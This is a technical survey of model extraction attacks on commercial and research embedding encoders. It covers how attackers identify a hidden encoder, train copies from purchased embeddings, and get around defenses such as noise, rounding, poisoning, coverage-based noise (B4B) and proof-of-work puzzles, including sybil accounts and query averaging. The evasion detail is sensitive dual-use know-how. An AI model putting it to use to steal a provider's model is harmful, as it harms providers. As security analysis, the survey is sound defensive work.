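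But a public backbone that is hard to guess offers little protection, because the attacker can try many. A hundred thousand embeddings cost about a dollar, and the attacker can reuse them to train a copy from each promising public network, then continue with the best. Each attempt with BERT base would take six hours and cost less than $5, though larger networks would cost more. A provider gets real protection only from a backbone that it has trained itself and never released, and training one is expensive.

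### Identifying the encoder behind a search service

Many companies use an encoder inside a search tool or a chatbot and show users only the results. An attacker who never sees an embedding can still often tell which encoder the product uses.

*Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (2024) identifies which encoder a service uses by constructing inputs that have a chosen embedding under one candidate encoder but not under others. If such an input makes the service respond as it should to that embedding, the service probably uses that candidate. The attacker needs only API access to the candidates.

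In Raelijohn and colleagues' attack, the attacker asks a search service a question, notes which documents come back, and runs the same search with each candidate encoder. The attacker then rules out any candidate that returns a different set. They tested 13 open encoders on services that return three documents without showing their order. Of 7,433 ordinary questions, 1,249 were enough to tell the encoders apart, as were all 11 of the random strings they tried. The attack assumes that the documents are public and that the right encoder is among the candidates.

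Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, dropped the second assumption. Their attacker had access to only 19 of 53 encoders and had to recognize when the service used none of them. The attacker identified the encoder every time from complete rankings, in 94.3% of attempts from the unordered top three results, and in 92.5% from only a chatbot's written answers. In the last case, the attacker adds text to a question so that one encoder retrieves passages on a chosen topic and other encoders don't, then checks whether the answer reflects that topic.

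Garra and colleagues conclude that a system gains little security by hiding its encoder. For an attacker who wants a copy, identifying the encoder mainly shows where to get one. The attacker can download an open encoder or buy a commercial encoder's embeddings from its provider. These attacks can't reveal which public network OpenAI's own encoder started from, because they recognize only encoders that the attacker can run.

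Services can make identification harder by returning only documents above a minimum similarity. In Raelijohn and colleagues' test, a threshold of 0.6 cut the number of revealing questions from 1,249 to 194 and the number of revealing random strings to zero. The threshold didn't change search quality for e5-large-v2, but it reduced the share of relevant documents found in the first thousand results from 97% to 82% for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular small encoder, and from 54% to 2% for LaBSE, a multilingual one.

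### Using a copy against the original

Tamber and colleagues warn, but didn't test, that an attacker could use a copy to write web pages that rank higher than they should, trying the pages on the copy before publishing them. Garra and colleagues' attack works because text tuned to one encoder usually fails on others, so a page tuned to an imperfect copy might also fail on the original.

A copy of an embedding model can help an attacker recover private text. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) trained a surrogate on a small set of leaked texts and their embeddings, without access to the victim's API, and used it to reconstruct other texts. Raelijohn and colleagues cite results for OpenAI embeddings of one set of questions. Overlap with the original text, measured from 0 to 1, rose from 0.14 with an earlier method to 0.22 with this one, so most of the wording was still lost.

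### Newer encoders

The commercial encoders have changed since 2024. *The Commercial Tax* (2026), a comparison of search encoders, still includes OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, but it uses Cohere's Embed v4 and adds Google's gemini-embedding-001 and Voyage AI's voyage-3.5. Nobody appears to have published a copy of any of these newer encoders or repeated Tamber and colleagues' attack on OpenAI's encoder. Elaasar and Lopes attacked commercial text encoders, but only with embedding inversion.

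The price of embeddings wouldn't stop an attempt. The same 680 million tokens would cost about $135 at Google's current rate for Gemini Embedding 2, although that model's tokenizer would give a somewhat different count. Training could cost more, because BERT may be too small to reproduce a much larger encoder, and its 512-token limit would prevent it from embedding long documents whole.

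## Why do noise, rounding and truncation fail to protect the outputs?

Prices and rate limits do little to stop an attacker, so a provider might try to make its embeddings harder to learn from. The simplest way is to alter every answer slightly, in the hope that customers won't notice and copies will suffer. Researchers have tested four such alterations on image encoders. The toy encoder's embedding of the cat sentence, (2, 2, 1), shows roughly what each one does:

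- Noise: the service adds a random amount to each number and returns, say, (2.1, 1.8, 1.1).
- Rounding: the service returns fewer decimals, so that 0.0123 becomes 0.01.
- Top-k: the service keeps the k numbers with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, the cat sentence becomes (2, 2, 0).
- Poisoning: for each query, the service works out which small change would do the most harm to a copy in training, and adds it.

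These defenses all face the same difficulty. Customers need embeddings that put similar inputs close together, and the attacker is trying to copy that property. If the service alters every answer the same way, a change large enough to spoil the attacker's training data will usually spoil customers' search results too. The provider could alter only the attacker's answers, but then it has to identify the attacker. *MISLEADER* (2025), a defense for classifiers, starts from the problem that a defender who cannot distinguish an attacker's queries has to treat all queries alike.

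### How much precision an embedding can lose

Rounding a 1,024-number embedding to two decimals barely changes its direction. If the embedding has length 1, the squares of its numbers add up to 1, so a typical number is about 1/32, or 0.03. Rounding changes each number by at most 0.005. If the errors spread evenly between −0.005 and 0.005, their average square is 0.01²/12, or about 0.0000083. The 1,024 squared errors then add up to about 0.0085, so the whole error has a length of √0.0085, or about 0.09. This error has no particular direction relative to the embedding, so the cosine similarity between the rounded embedding and the original stays near 0.996.

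Rounding greatly reduces the data in an embedding but barely changes its meaning. If the numbers follow a bell curve, each one carries less than 4 bits after rounding instead of 32, and the embedding shrinks from 32,768 bits to about 3,800. Customers would hardly notice the error, and it would hold back an attacker's copy only if that copy were already nearly perfect.

Rounding an embedding to one decimal turns every number smaller than 0.05 in magnitude into zero. Only about one in nine numbers stays nonzero, and the cosine similarity to the original drops to roughly 0.67. The provider has to round this coarsely before it could hinder an attacker, and that makes the product much worse for customers.

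Some experiments use coarser values than two decimals and lose little accuracy. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) converted an image encoder's embeddings into binary strings long enough to keep most of the information. A CIFAR10 classifier trained on these strings scored 88.8%, against 90.4% with the original embeddings. The shorter embeddings that OpenAI and Google offer are also a form of truncation, and since they are useful enough to sell, an attacker could probably use them to train a useful copy.

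Truncation is still recommended as a defense. *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025), which covers encoders for networks of linked data, suggests shortening embeddings or adding a little noise, and warns that too much of either will lower accuracy. It also suggests returning only the similarity scores between the outputs of the model's two encoders. That would leak less, but customers couldn't store embeddings, search them or train a classifier on them, so the provider would be selling a different service.

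### Why training removes noise

In the linear model from earlier, the input (1, 0, 0) returned the first column of the secret weights, (2, 1). Suppose the service adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each output. One query then gives each weight in that column to within about 0.1, and averaging 100 noisy answers to the same query gives it to within about 0.01, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. The service could block this by always returning the same noisy answer to the same input, but the attacker can send different inputs instead. The same six weights determine every output, so solving for them across many inputs also averages out the noise.

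Training a deep surrogate has a similar effect. Let v be the true embedding of an input, s the surrogate's output and n the noise, which averages zero. The average squared error over the noise (written E) is:

$$E\,\lVert s - (v + n)\rVert^2 = \lVert s - v\rVert^2 + E\,\lVert n\rVert^2$$

Noise adds the same amount to the average loss whatever the surrogate outputs, so the surrogate with the lowest average loss is still the one that returns the true embeddings. This holds over many queries, and an attacker who makes only a few risks training a surrogate that memorizes the noise. Rounding errors mostly behave like noise, since they differ from one input to the next.

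Customers cannot remove the noise as easily as attackers can. A search tool stores one embedding per document, along with its noise. The customer could embed each document a hundred times and average the results, but this would cost a hundred times as much. A classifier trained on noisy embeddings can learn to allow for the noise, but the embedding of every new input still contains fresh noise. The attacker deals with noise only while training the copy, which then returns clean embeddings.

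Dziedzic and colleagues' tests with noise seem at first to contradict this argument. They report that noise lowered the attacker's accuracy by up to 10 points and customers' accuracy by only 1 or 2. The attacker sent 9,000 CIFAR10 images and trained the copy with mean squared error, and the customer trained a small network on the noisy embeddings. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR10 in percent, for noise with a mean of 0 and a mean of 10.

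| Standard deviation | Customer, average 0 | Copy, average 0 | Customer, average 10 | Copy, average 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 66.7 | 66.3 | 67.1 | 66.3 |
| 1 | 63.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 56.9 |
| 2 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 67.9 | 56.8 |
| 3 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 64.0 | 56.9 |
| 4 | 63.1 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 55.8 |

With noise that averaged zero, the customer and the copy stayed within a point of each other at every noise level. The whole 10-point gap came from noise that averaged 10, and it barely changed as the noise became more random. The constant 10 the service added to every number hurt the copy, probably because much of the copy's training went into reproducing it, while the customer's network could easily adjust for the constant.

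Dziedzic and colleagues call this attacker "non-adaptive", meaning that the attacker doesn't adjust to the defense. An attacker could easily do so by subtracting the average of each number over all the embeddings received, which removes the constant without another query.

A customer who searches by cosine similarity would also have to do this. If the toy service added 10 to every number, the similarity between the cat and kitten sentences would rise from 0.89 to 0.998, and the similarity between the cat and central bank sentences from 0 to 0.98. A small amount of added noise could then change the order of the results.

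### What customers lost and what copies lost

Liu and colleagues tested top-k and rounding against StolenEncoder. Their three victim encoders were trained on STL10, Food101 and CIFAR10 and returned 512 numbers per image. The task was to classify traffic signs. The customer trained and tested a classifier on the altered embeddings. The attacker used them to train a copy of the encoder, then built a classifier on the copy. The table averages the results over the three victims.

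| Defense | Customer | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.4% |
| Round to 2 decimals | 78.1% | 77.6% |
| Round to 1 decimal | 69.8% | 77.0% |
| Keep the 100 largest numbers | 75.8% | 77.3% |
| Keep the 30 largest | 64.0% | 71.7% |
| Keep the 10 largest | 50.9% | 62.0% |

Rounding and truncation reduced accuracy more for customers than for the copied encoders. Rounding to one decimal lowered customers' accuracy by almost nine points and the copies' by less than half a point. Keeping only 10 of the 512 numbers in each embedding lowered customers' accuracy by 28 points and the copies' by 15. Liu and colleagues write that neither accuracy is sensitive to rounding, which is true of the copies but not of customers at one decimal.

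Truncation probably fails because the surrogate smooths out the errors it introduces. A value just under the cutoff becomes zero for one image, while the same value for a similar image may fall just above the cutoff and survive. The surrogate can't reproduce such abrupt jumps exactly, so it learns something in between, which may be closer to the original embedding than the truncated outputs it was trained on.

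Sha and colleagues also found that noise hurts the customer more than the attacker. They attacked a CIFAR10 encoder with Cont-Steal, using STL10 images both as queries and as the downstream task. As the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0 to 10, the copy's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 41.0%, while the customer's fell from 73.4% to 9.8%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. They report that top-k weakened their attack more than any other defense but also strongly limited the victim's usefulness, and that rounding had little effect on either the attack or the victim's usefulness. Wu and colleagues repeated all three tests with RDA, the attack that averages several answers per image, and came to much the same conclusions.

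Dubiński and colleagues ran a larger test in which every user got noise of the same strength. This was a baseline for their own defense, which adds more noise as a customer reaches more of the embedding space. The victim was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the attacker sent 50,000 ImageNet images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| User | Standard deviation of noise | CIFAR10 | STL10 | House numbers | Clothing |
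|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 0 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 75.5 | 91.2 |
| Customer | 0.1 | 90.2 | 95.2 | 75.3 | 91.2 |
| Customer | 10 | 65.1 | 76.4 | 33.2 | 65.8 |
| Copy | 0 | 65.2 | 64.9 | 63.1 | 88.5 |
| Copy | 0.1 | 64.9 | 64.6 | 62.4 | 88.4 |
| Copy | 10 | 36.3 | 32.6 | 20.6 | 74.9 |

Weak noise cost everyone less than a point. Strong noise cost customers between 19 and 42 points and the copy between 14 and 43.

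Dubiński and colleagues tested no noise with a standard deviation between 0.1 and 10 here. Elsewhere in the paper they write that customers' accuracy falls to 10% at a standard deviation of about 0.5, which is hard to reconcile with 65% on CIFAR10 at twenty times as much noise. The effect of the noise also depends on the scale of the embeddings. This encoder evidently returns fairly large numbers, since noise of 0.1 made no difference. In an embedding of 1,024 numbers scaled to length 1, the same noise would be about three times as long as the embedding.

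### Why poisoning needs to know the customer's task

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz designed prediction poisoning for classifiers. It relies on customers often needing only the top class. Suppose a service finds that a picture is 70% likely to be a cat, 20% a dog and 10% a truck. It could return 40% cat, 35% truck and 25% dog, and a customer who reads only the top answer would lose nothing. An attacker who trains on the probabilities would learn that cats look more like trucks than like dogs. *Let Them Steal* (2026) explains that the defense chooses the false probabilities so that the attacker's training update points as far as possible from the correct direction.

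An embedding has no top answer that the service can preserve while changing the rest. If the provider of the toy encoder knew that a customer only wanted to separate animals from finance, it could scramble the first and third numbers, because that task uses only the second. The same change would ruin the embeddings for a customer who separates cats from kittens.

Dziedzic and colleagues work this out formally. The provider has two aims:

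1. The attacker's training update should be as different as possible from the update that the true embedding would have caused.
2. The update to the customer's own classifier should stay as close as possible to what it would have been.

For an embedding y, the customer's update is:

$$-\nabla_{\phi}\, J\big(G(y; \phi),\, t\big)$$

Here G is the customer's classifier, φ its weights, J its loss and t the correct label. The provider can compute neither update because it sees neither model. It would need stand-ins for the attacker's surrogate and the customer's classifier, a guess at the losses both sides use, and t, which the customer never sends. Different customers also have different labels for the same picture, so one altered embedding would have to suit them all.

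Dziedzic and colleagues mention that a provider could make customers choose a particular task. Cohere's input categories are a step in that direction, but Cohere still doesn't know which classes the customer has in mind. A provider that did know the classes could return labels, which give an attacker much less information than embeddings.

Liu and colleagues tested a version of poisoning that ignores the customer's task and limits only the size of the change. The service picks the change δ that most increases StolenEncoder's loss:

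$$\max_{\delta}\; d\big(v(x)+\delta,\, s(x)\big) + \lambda\, d\big(v(x)+\delta,\, s(A(x))\big) \quad \text{with } \lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

As before, v is the victim, s the surrogate, A(x) an altered version of the image and d the distance between embeddings. ε limits the size of the change. Suppose the true embedding of a cat picture is (2, 2, 1) and the surrogate returns (2, 1, 2). Ignoring the λ term, the worst change of length 1.41 moves the answer from the true embedding directly away from the surrogate's, to (2, 3, 0). A surrogate trained towards that point overshoots the true embedding.

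The provider doesn't have the attacker's surrogate, so Liu and colleagues let it train one on its own training data, with exactly the attacker's loss, image alterations and other settings. A real provider would have to guess these. Even with this help, raising ε, the limit on the length of the change, usually lowered customers' accuracy along with the copy's. At the largest ε, 10, both averaged about 54% over the three victims, down from 78% for customers and 77% for the copy.

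### Where perturbation does slow an attacker

Poisoning worked well in one of Liu and colleagues' tests. For the victim encoder trained on CIFAR10, a limit of 3 cut the copy's accuracy on traffic signs from 79.4% to 71.1%, while the customer's rose from 80.7% to 82.4%. With the other victims, the same limit hurt customers about as much as the copy. Customers of the Food101 encoder lost 5.6 points and the copy 5.3, and with the STL10 encoder both lost about one, so a provider couldn't count on the CIFAR10 result.

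Poisoning can also hurt a copy more than it hurts customers if the provider accepts a large drop in customers' accuracy. When Liu and colleagues limited the change to each number instead of the total length of the change, a limit of 0.05 lowered the copies' accuracy by about 20 points on average and customers' accuracy by about 13. A customer who lost 13 points would probably switch to another service. *BESA* also reports that an attacker can largely undo changes of this kind, raising the accuracy of copies by up to 24.63%.

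*JudgeStealer* (2026), a study of how attackers copy language models that grade other models' answers, describes a more ambitious defense. The defense chooses a perturbation that limits how much an attacker could recover from the outputs while keeping them useful, and the paper calls it robust even to attackers who adapt. The paper suggests applying the same method to embeddings through clipping, randomized rounding or calibrated noise. But that suggestion is for a chatbot service that returns embeddings or probabilities alongside its text, which the defense leaves unchanged. For a company that sells embeddings, the defense would alter the product itself.

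Noise may protect better against embedding inversion, which reconstructs a text from its embedding, than against training a copy of the encoder. Inversion has to get individual words right from a single embedding, so small errors matter more than they do in training a copy, where they can average out over millions of embeddings. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) tests noise that customers add to protect their own stored data. A small amount left search quality intact and lowered a score for the overlap between the reconstructed and original text by 10%. Adding more noise badly hurt both search and reconstruction. The paper notes that an attacker who trained on noisy embeddings might recover more.

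Perturbation gave the defender a clearer advantage when Dziedzic and colleagues applied it to only some of the embeddings. Attackers who use contrastive losses often send two altered versions of the same image, so the service compared each new embedding with those it had already returned and replaced any close match with large random numbers. An attacker who sent two versions of every image lost 7 to 12 points on CIFAR10, and customers lost about 1 to 2. However, StolenEncoder sends each image only once, so this defense would rarely affect it.

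## Can a service stop copying by tracking and charging each customer?

Adding noise to every answer hurts customers as well as thieves, so a provider would like to add it only to the answers a thief receives. *Bucks for Buckets* (B4B), by Dubiński and colleagues, tries to do this by tracking each account's coverage, the share of the embedding space that its embeddings have reached, and adding more noise as coverage grows. A customer with one job, such as sorting photographs of clothes, gets embeddings from a small region of the space, while someone copying the encoder wants to see how it handles all kinds of input.

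In the published tests, B4B severely degraded the copies and lowered customers' accuracy by less than one percentage point. But all the customers had narrow tasks, and the attackers made only modest efforts to get around the defense.

### Counting buckets

To measure coverage, B4B divides the embedding space into 4,096 regions, called buckets, and records which ones an account's embeddings land in. It assigns buckets by locality-sensitive hashing, a method that tends to put similar embeddings in the same bucket. In the common version, the service picks random directions and checks whether an embedding's dot product with each one is positive or negative. Twelve directions give 2¹² = 4,096 possible combinations of signs.

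Two directions, (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 1), give four buckets. The toy encoder's cat sentence, (2, 2, 1), has dot products of 4 and 1 with these directions, and the kitten sentence, (1, 2, 2), has 3 and 1, so both land in the "plus, plus" bucket. The central bank sentence, (1, −2, 2), has −1 and 5, so it lands in "minus, plus". A customer who embeds only the two animal sentences has covered a quarter of the buckets, and adding the bank sentence raises this to half.

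With twelve random directions, the cat and kitten sentences would share a bucket about 14% of the time, compared with once in 4,096 for the cat and bank sentences. Even a narrow task's queries would therefore spread over many buckets, but they would reach new ones slowly. Recording which buckets an account has used takes one bit per bucket, or 512 bytes per account. Comparing every pair of an account's embeddings would also measure variety, but the work would grow with the square of the number of queries.

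Dubiński and colleagues measured coverage on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the SSL method SimSiam. After 50,000 queries, images of clothing, house numbers and CIFAR10 objects each filled less than 30% of the buckets. ImageNet photographs filled about 80% after 100,000 queries, and pictures from LAION-5B, a huge web-scraped dataset, also filled a large share. Coverage for images of ImageNet's dog breeds alone fell between these two groups.

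ImageNet images filled all the buckets after about 50,000 queries when there were 256, but never filled more than 40% of them when there were 16,384.

### How fast the noise grows

B4B converts coverage into the standard deviation σ of the noise it adds to each number in an embedding:

$$\sigma = \lambda \left( e^{\,\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\,\cdot\, c/\beta} - 1 \right)$$

Here c is the account's coverage, from 0 to 1. The provider chooses β, the coverage it considers excessive, and α, the noise an account gets at that coverage. The third setting, λ, keeps the noise close to zero before then. In the main experiment, λ = 10⁻⁶, α = 1 and β = 0.8, and the formula simplifies to σ = 10⁻⁶ × (10^(7.5c) − 1). Each additional ten percentage points of coverage multiplies the noise by about 5.6.

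| Coverage | Noise (σ) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0002 |
| 50% | 0.006 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.18 |
| 80% | 1 |
| 90% | 5.6 |

Dubiński and colleagues also defended a vision transformer trained with another SSL method, DINO. Its embeddings had about 1,000 times the magnitude, so they had to raise α to 1,000. OpenAI's embeddings have a magnitude of 1 and would need a lower α. Without that change, the noise added at 60% coverage would have 1.75 times the magnitude of a 3,072-number embedding.

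### Separate coordinates for each account

An attacker could avoid the noise by opening several accounts, called sybil accounts, and sending a narrow set of queries from each. To make the results hard to combine, B4B applies a secret, randomly chosen transformation to each account's embeddings. The transformation may shuffle the order of the numbers, insert constants among them, apply an affine transformation (multiply the embedding by a matrix and add a fixed vector) or convert the embedding to a binary string. The provider can also combine these transformations.

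Suppose the toy service swaps the first and third numbers in account B's embeddings and leaves account A's unchanged. Account B gets (1, 2, 2) for the cat sentence, which is what account A gets for the kitten sentence. A surrogate trained on both accounts' embeddings would have conflicting training targets. The swap doesn't hurt either customer, because the cosine similarity between cat and kitten is 8/9 in both accounts.

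A customer's classifier can adjust to most of these changes. On the SimSiam encoder, affine transformations, padding and shuffling lowered accuracy by less than a point on the tasks tested. Binary strings lowered it more, by 7 points on house numbers with SimSiam and 11 with DINO.

Search is more sensitive to these transformations than classification, the only use Dubiński and colleagues tested. Shuffling preserves every cosine similarity, but a general affine transformation doesn't. If the service multiplied the first number of every toy embedding by 10, the cat sentence's similarity to the kitten sentence would rise from 0.89 to 0.98, and its similarity to the central bank sentence would rise from 0 to 0.95. A classifier could compensate by shrinking the weight on the first number, but a search tool that compares embeddings directly would lose most of the difference between the two similarities.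 A provider with search customers would have to use only rotations and shuffles, which preserve all similarities.

### What happened to the copies

In the main experiment, Dubiński and colleagues gave every account its own affine transformation and trained surrogates with the InfoNCE loss. The table gives linear evaluation accuracy on CIFAR10 in percent. LAION stands for LAION-5B.

| User | Queries | Without B4B | With B4B |
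|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | All CIFAR10 images | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| Attacker, one account | 50,000 from ImageNet | 65.2 | 35.7 |
| Attacker, one account | 100,000 from ImageNet | 68.1 | 12.0 |
| Attacker, one account | 100,000 from LAION | 64.9 | 41.0 |
| Attacker, two accounts | 50,000 each from ImageNet | | 39.6 |
| Attacker, four accounts | 25,000 each from ImageNet | | 34.0 |
| Attacker, six accounts | 16,700 each from ImageNet | | 26.6 |

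Without B4B, doubling the ImageNet queries improved the copy, but with B4B it reduced the copy's accuracy to little better than guessing. Results were similar on the DINO encoder, where 100,000 queries produced a copy with 75.1% accuracy without B4B and 19.3% with it. B4B lowered customers' accuracy by 0.3 points.

The size of the noise in these tests is uncertain. The attacker with 50,000 ImageNet queries should have been below 80% coverage, so the formula gives a σ below 1. Yet this attacker's copy scored about the same as one trained on embeddings with a constant σ of 10 (36.3%). Dubiński and colleagues don't explain why.

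### How an attacker could adapt

The 12.0% result comes from an attacker who trained on every embedding, including the noisiest. An attacker who kept only the first 50,000 would presumably have got the 35.7% copy. Stopping even earlier might have worked better, because the formula adds almost no noise below 50% coverage, but the published tests include no single-account attack with fewer than 50,000 queries.

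An attacker can also get around the noise by repeating queries. A second query with the same image falls in the same bucket and doesn't increase coverage, so if the service draws fresh noise each time, the attacker can average many answers per image, as Wu and colleagues' RDA attack does. A hundred repeats would reduce a σ of 1 to 0.1, and constant noise of 0.1 lowered the score of a copy of this encoder by less than a point. Doing this for 50,000 images would take 5 million queries, which would cost $600 at Google's current price.

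A trained filter might also remove some of the noise. The attack *BESA* trains its own encoders, adds noise to their outputs and trains a small network to restore the originals. Against constant noise with a σ of about 0.45, the level B4B reaches at roughly 75% coverage, this filter raised a StolenEncoder copy's accuracy on CIFAR10 from 62.3% to 78.6%. But the noise was the same for every query and the encoders were different, so the result is only weak evidence of what the filter could do against B4B.

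The attackers with several accounts also had to use some of their queries to combine those accounts. To combine two accounts, they sent the same 10,000 images from both and fitted a linear model that translated one account's embeddings into the other's coordinates. Their total budget was fixed at 100,000 queries, so an attacker with six accounts used 60,000 on the shared images, and one with ten had none left for training. Dubiński and colleagues conclude that adding accounts makes copying impractical, but Google charges $1.20 for 10,000 images, so an attacker who needs more queries can buy them.

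The translation should also be easier than this test suggests. The two accounts receive the same encoder's embeddings under different affine transformations, so if the provider uses invertible matrices, an exact affine map between the accounts exists. With noise-free embeddings of 2,048 numbers, an attacker could compute that map from 2,049 well-chosen images, using the same algebra that recovered the linear model earlier. Each of the six accounts sent only a third as many queries as the 50,000-query attacker and should have received less noise, yet their pooled copy was worse. Badly fitted maps probably caused much of that loss.

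Dubiński and colleagues consider a less conspicuous plan, in which each account shares some images with the next one, forming a chain. They reject it because the number of maps would grow "super-exponentially". But as they describe the plan, a chain of n accounts needs only n − 1 maps, although accumulating errors would still limit its length. An attacker might also avoid the maps by training one surrogate with a separate final layer to learn each account's coordinates, but the paper doesn't test this approach.

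A defense can also make sybil attacks harder by judging each account on very few queries. *D-ADD* (2025) proposes a detector for classifiers that examines at most 64 recent queries from each account, and estimates that evading it would take thousands of accounts. An attacker sending 100,000 queries at 64 per account would need about 1,560 accounts, which is consistent with that estimate. But the detector compares queries class by class, so it doesn't directly apply to encoders, which return no classes.

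### Narrow queries can still teach a lot

B4B's premise is that copying an encoder takes varied queries. The vision attacks only partly support this. Varied images made the best copies, but Dziedzic and colleagues got a fairly good copy of a small encoder trained on CIFAR10 by querying it with only pictures of house numbers.

B4B would probably not have stopped that attack. When Dubiński and colleagues measured coverage on a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10, images of house numbers filled fewer buckets than CIFAR10's own images. On the larger SimSiam encoder, 50,000 images of house numbers filled less than 30% of the buckets, and at that coverage B4B adds noise with σ of at most 0.0002. Every attack in the B4B paper used ImageNet or LAION, so the defense remains untested against attacks that use a narrow set of images.

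A thief may also want to copy only part of the encoder. A company that wants a rival search tool for medical papers could query with medical text and stay in one region of the embedding space. A customer who has already embedded their documents could also stay in one region, because they only need to copy how the encoder embeds questions to search those documents.

### Customers who resemble thieves

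Dubiński and colleagues assume that a provider trains its encoder on much more diverse data than any one customer sends. For an encoder trained on ImageNet, they expect customers to have tasks like classifying CIFAR10 images or house numbers. But a customer building a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object would send the same images as the attacker in their experiment, and B4B would treat the two alike. A company building a web search engine would also embed the same kinds of web passages and search questions that Tamber and colleagues used to make their copies.

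Raising β lets the provider tolerate customers with broader data, but it also gives attackers more clean embeddings. Lowering β to 0.3 reduced a customer's accuracy on CIFAR10 from 90.4% to 88.1%. Lowering α to 0.1 as well brought it back to 90.2% and held the accuracy of a copy made with 50,000 queries to 20.0%. But under those settings the formula gives a σ of about 215 at 50% coverage, so a customer with somewhat broader data would receive almost pure noise.

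Search customers have a further problem because they store embeddings and compare them for years. Coverage only grows, so a document embedded in the third year could carry far more noise than one from the first. The noise could also give two copies of the same document different embeddings, and every new query would carry the highest level of noise so far. A provider's mistake spoils some of a classifier's predictions, but it spoils a search tool's stored data, which the customer would have to pay to embed again from an account that the service already penalizes.

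The transformations also make embeddings from different accounts incompatible. Two departments with separate accounts couldn't search a shared collection, and a company that lost its account would have to embed everything again unless the provider kept the old transformation. Cohere has published embeddings of web passages, which customers can search only if all accounts share one coordinate system. A provider could link accounts for honest customers, but it would then have to decide which requests for linking to trust.

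The evidence on customers comes from two vision encoders and four easy classification tasks, and doesn't cover text or search. *BESA* claims that providers have widely adopted perturbation defenses, but its example is a laboratory experiment by Liu and colleagues, which is weak evidence of what companies do. *BESA* also notes that anomalous queries are hard to define in practice, which is the main problem for B4B.

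Coverage may be a better guide where the provider has a natural way to divide up the space. *ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2025) extended the idea to graph neural networks, which make predictions about items linked in a network, such as people on a social platform. The provider divides its training network into communities, groups whose members have more links to each other than to outsiders. It assigns each query to the nearest community and perturbs the answers more as a user's queries reach more communities.

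Xu and colleagues first tested the premise of their defense and found that attackers who queried many communities got better copies than attackers who queried similar items. They report that the defense stopped copying on six datasets, even when three kinds of attacker adapted to it, and preserved accuracy for customers. Their examples of honest use are local, such as detecting fraud in one part of a payment network. A customer who analyzes the whole network would have the same problem as the web search company.

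### Looking for suspicious queries

Some detectors look at the pattern of an account's queries instead of their coverage. PRADA, designed for classifiers, is based on the assumption that the distances between an honest customer's queries follow a normal distribution, and it flags the unnatural spacing of queries that an attacker has generated. Dziedzic and colleagues point out that such methods don't generalize to attackers who send ordinary photographs, which are enough to copy an encoder.

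A provider can more easily detect two altered versions of the same picture. Dziedzic and colleagues' defense compares each query with the user's earlier ones and returns random numbers when two match closely. Storing the images would take too much space, so the defense stores the outputs of the projection head, and comparing these gave fewer errors than comparing embeddings. Only the provider has the head, so an attacker can't easily check in advance which pairs the defense will catch.

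An attacker who needs two versions of each image can send them from different accounts, so the provider would have to search every account's history for matches. Honest customers also send near-duplicates, such as consecutive video frames or several photographs of one product, so replacing the embeddings of near-duplicates with random numbers would damage their data.

### Making users solve a puzzle

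A provider could also leave the embeddings unchanged and make users' computers do more work for each answer. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022), the service withholds each answer until the user's computer has solved a puzzle, and gives harder puzzles to users who appear to be learning too much. The method was designed for classifiers.

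The puzzle is Hashcash, which also underlies bitcoin mining. The server sends a string of characters, and the user's computer looks for a suffix that makes the hash of the combined string start with k zeros in binary. A hash is a fixed-length value computed from the text. Nobody can predict it without computing it, so the computer has to try suffixes one by one. This takes about 2ᵏ attempts on average, or about a thousand for k = 10 and a million for k = 20, while the server checks the answer with a single hash. Each extra zero doubles the work. The original version counted zeros in hexadecimal, where each extra zero multiplies the work by 16. Solving times rose from under a second for five zeros to about 20 seconds for six and 511 for seven, so the difficulty could not be finely adjusted.

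To decide how hard the puzzle should be, the service estimates how much each answer reveals about its training data. It uses PATE, a method from privacy research:

1. The provider splits its training data among many separate classifiers, called teachers. The experiments used 50 for CIFAR10 and 250 for simpler datasets.
2. The teachers vote on each query. If nearly all agree, no single teacher's data affects the answer much, and the query has a low privacy cost. If the votes are split, the cost is high.
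3. The service adds up each user's costs and compares the total with what an ordinary customer would have accumulated after the same number of queries.
4. The difference x sets the solving time, which is proportional to 1.0075ˣ. A difference of 100 roughly doubles the time, and a difference of 500 multiplies it by 42.

The table shows the results for a CIFAR10 classifier with 95.6% accuracy. The ordinary user sends the same kind of images as the victim's training data, and the times include answering the queries.

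| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 CIFAR10 images | 148 s | 182 s | 65.7% |
| MixMatch attack | 8,000 CIFAR10 images | 132 s | 163 s | 91.7% |
| Knockoff attack | 30,000 CIFAR100 images | 494 s | 86,185 s | 87.8% |
| DataFree attack | 20 million generated images | 322,000 s | 2,950,000 s | 87.2% |

The Knockoff attacker, who queried with a different set of photographs, took 174 times as long. But MixMatch, the most successful attack, was hardly slowed. It needs few answers because it also learns from suitable unlabeled images, and its queries receive puzzles like those a customer gets. The defense mainly slows attackers who lack suitable data.

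The 174-fold delay also amounts to only 24 hours of computing. Fukuda (2023) objects in *Proof of Spacetime as a Defensive Technique Against Model Extraction Attacks* that an attacker can overcome the puzzles by adding computing power. The inventors accept that faster machines solve the puzzles sooner and that attackers can spread separate puzzles over many computers. An attacker can also spread queries over many accounts. The inventors suggest pricing each query without regard to the account's history, but leave the testing to future work.

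### No meter for embeddings

Dziedzic and colleagues explain that the calibration has no direct equivalent for encoders. PATE counts votes for classes, and an encoder doesn't output classes. Entropy, another measure of a prediction's uncertainty, needs probabilities, which an embedding doesn't contain. The provider could compute the entropy of the input image, but that would measure how complicated the image is, not how much information the encoder's answer reveals. The method also needs a typical customer to compare with. For a classifier, that is someone whose inputs resemble the training data, but almost any input to an encoder could be legitimate.

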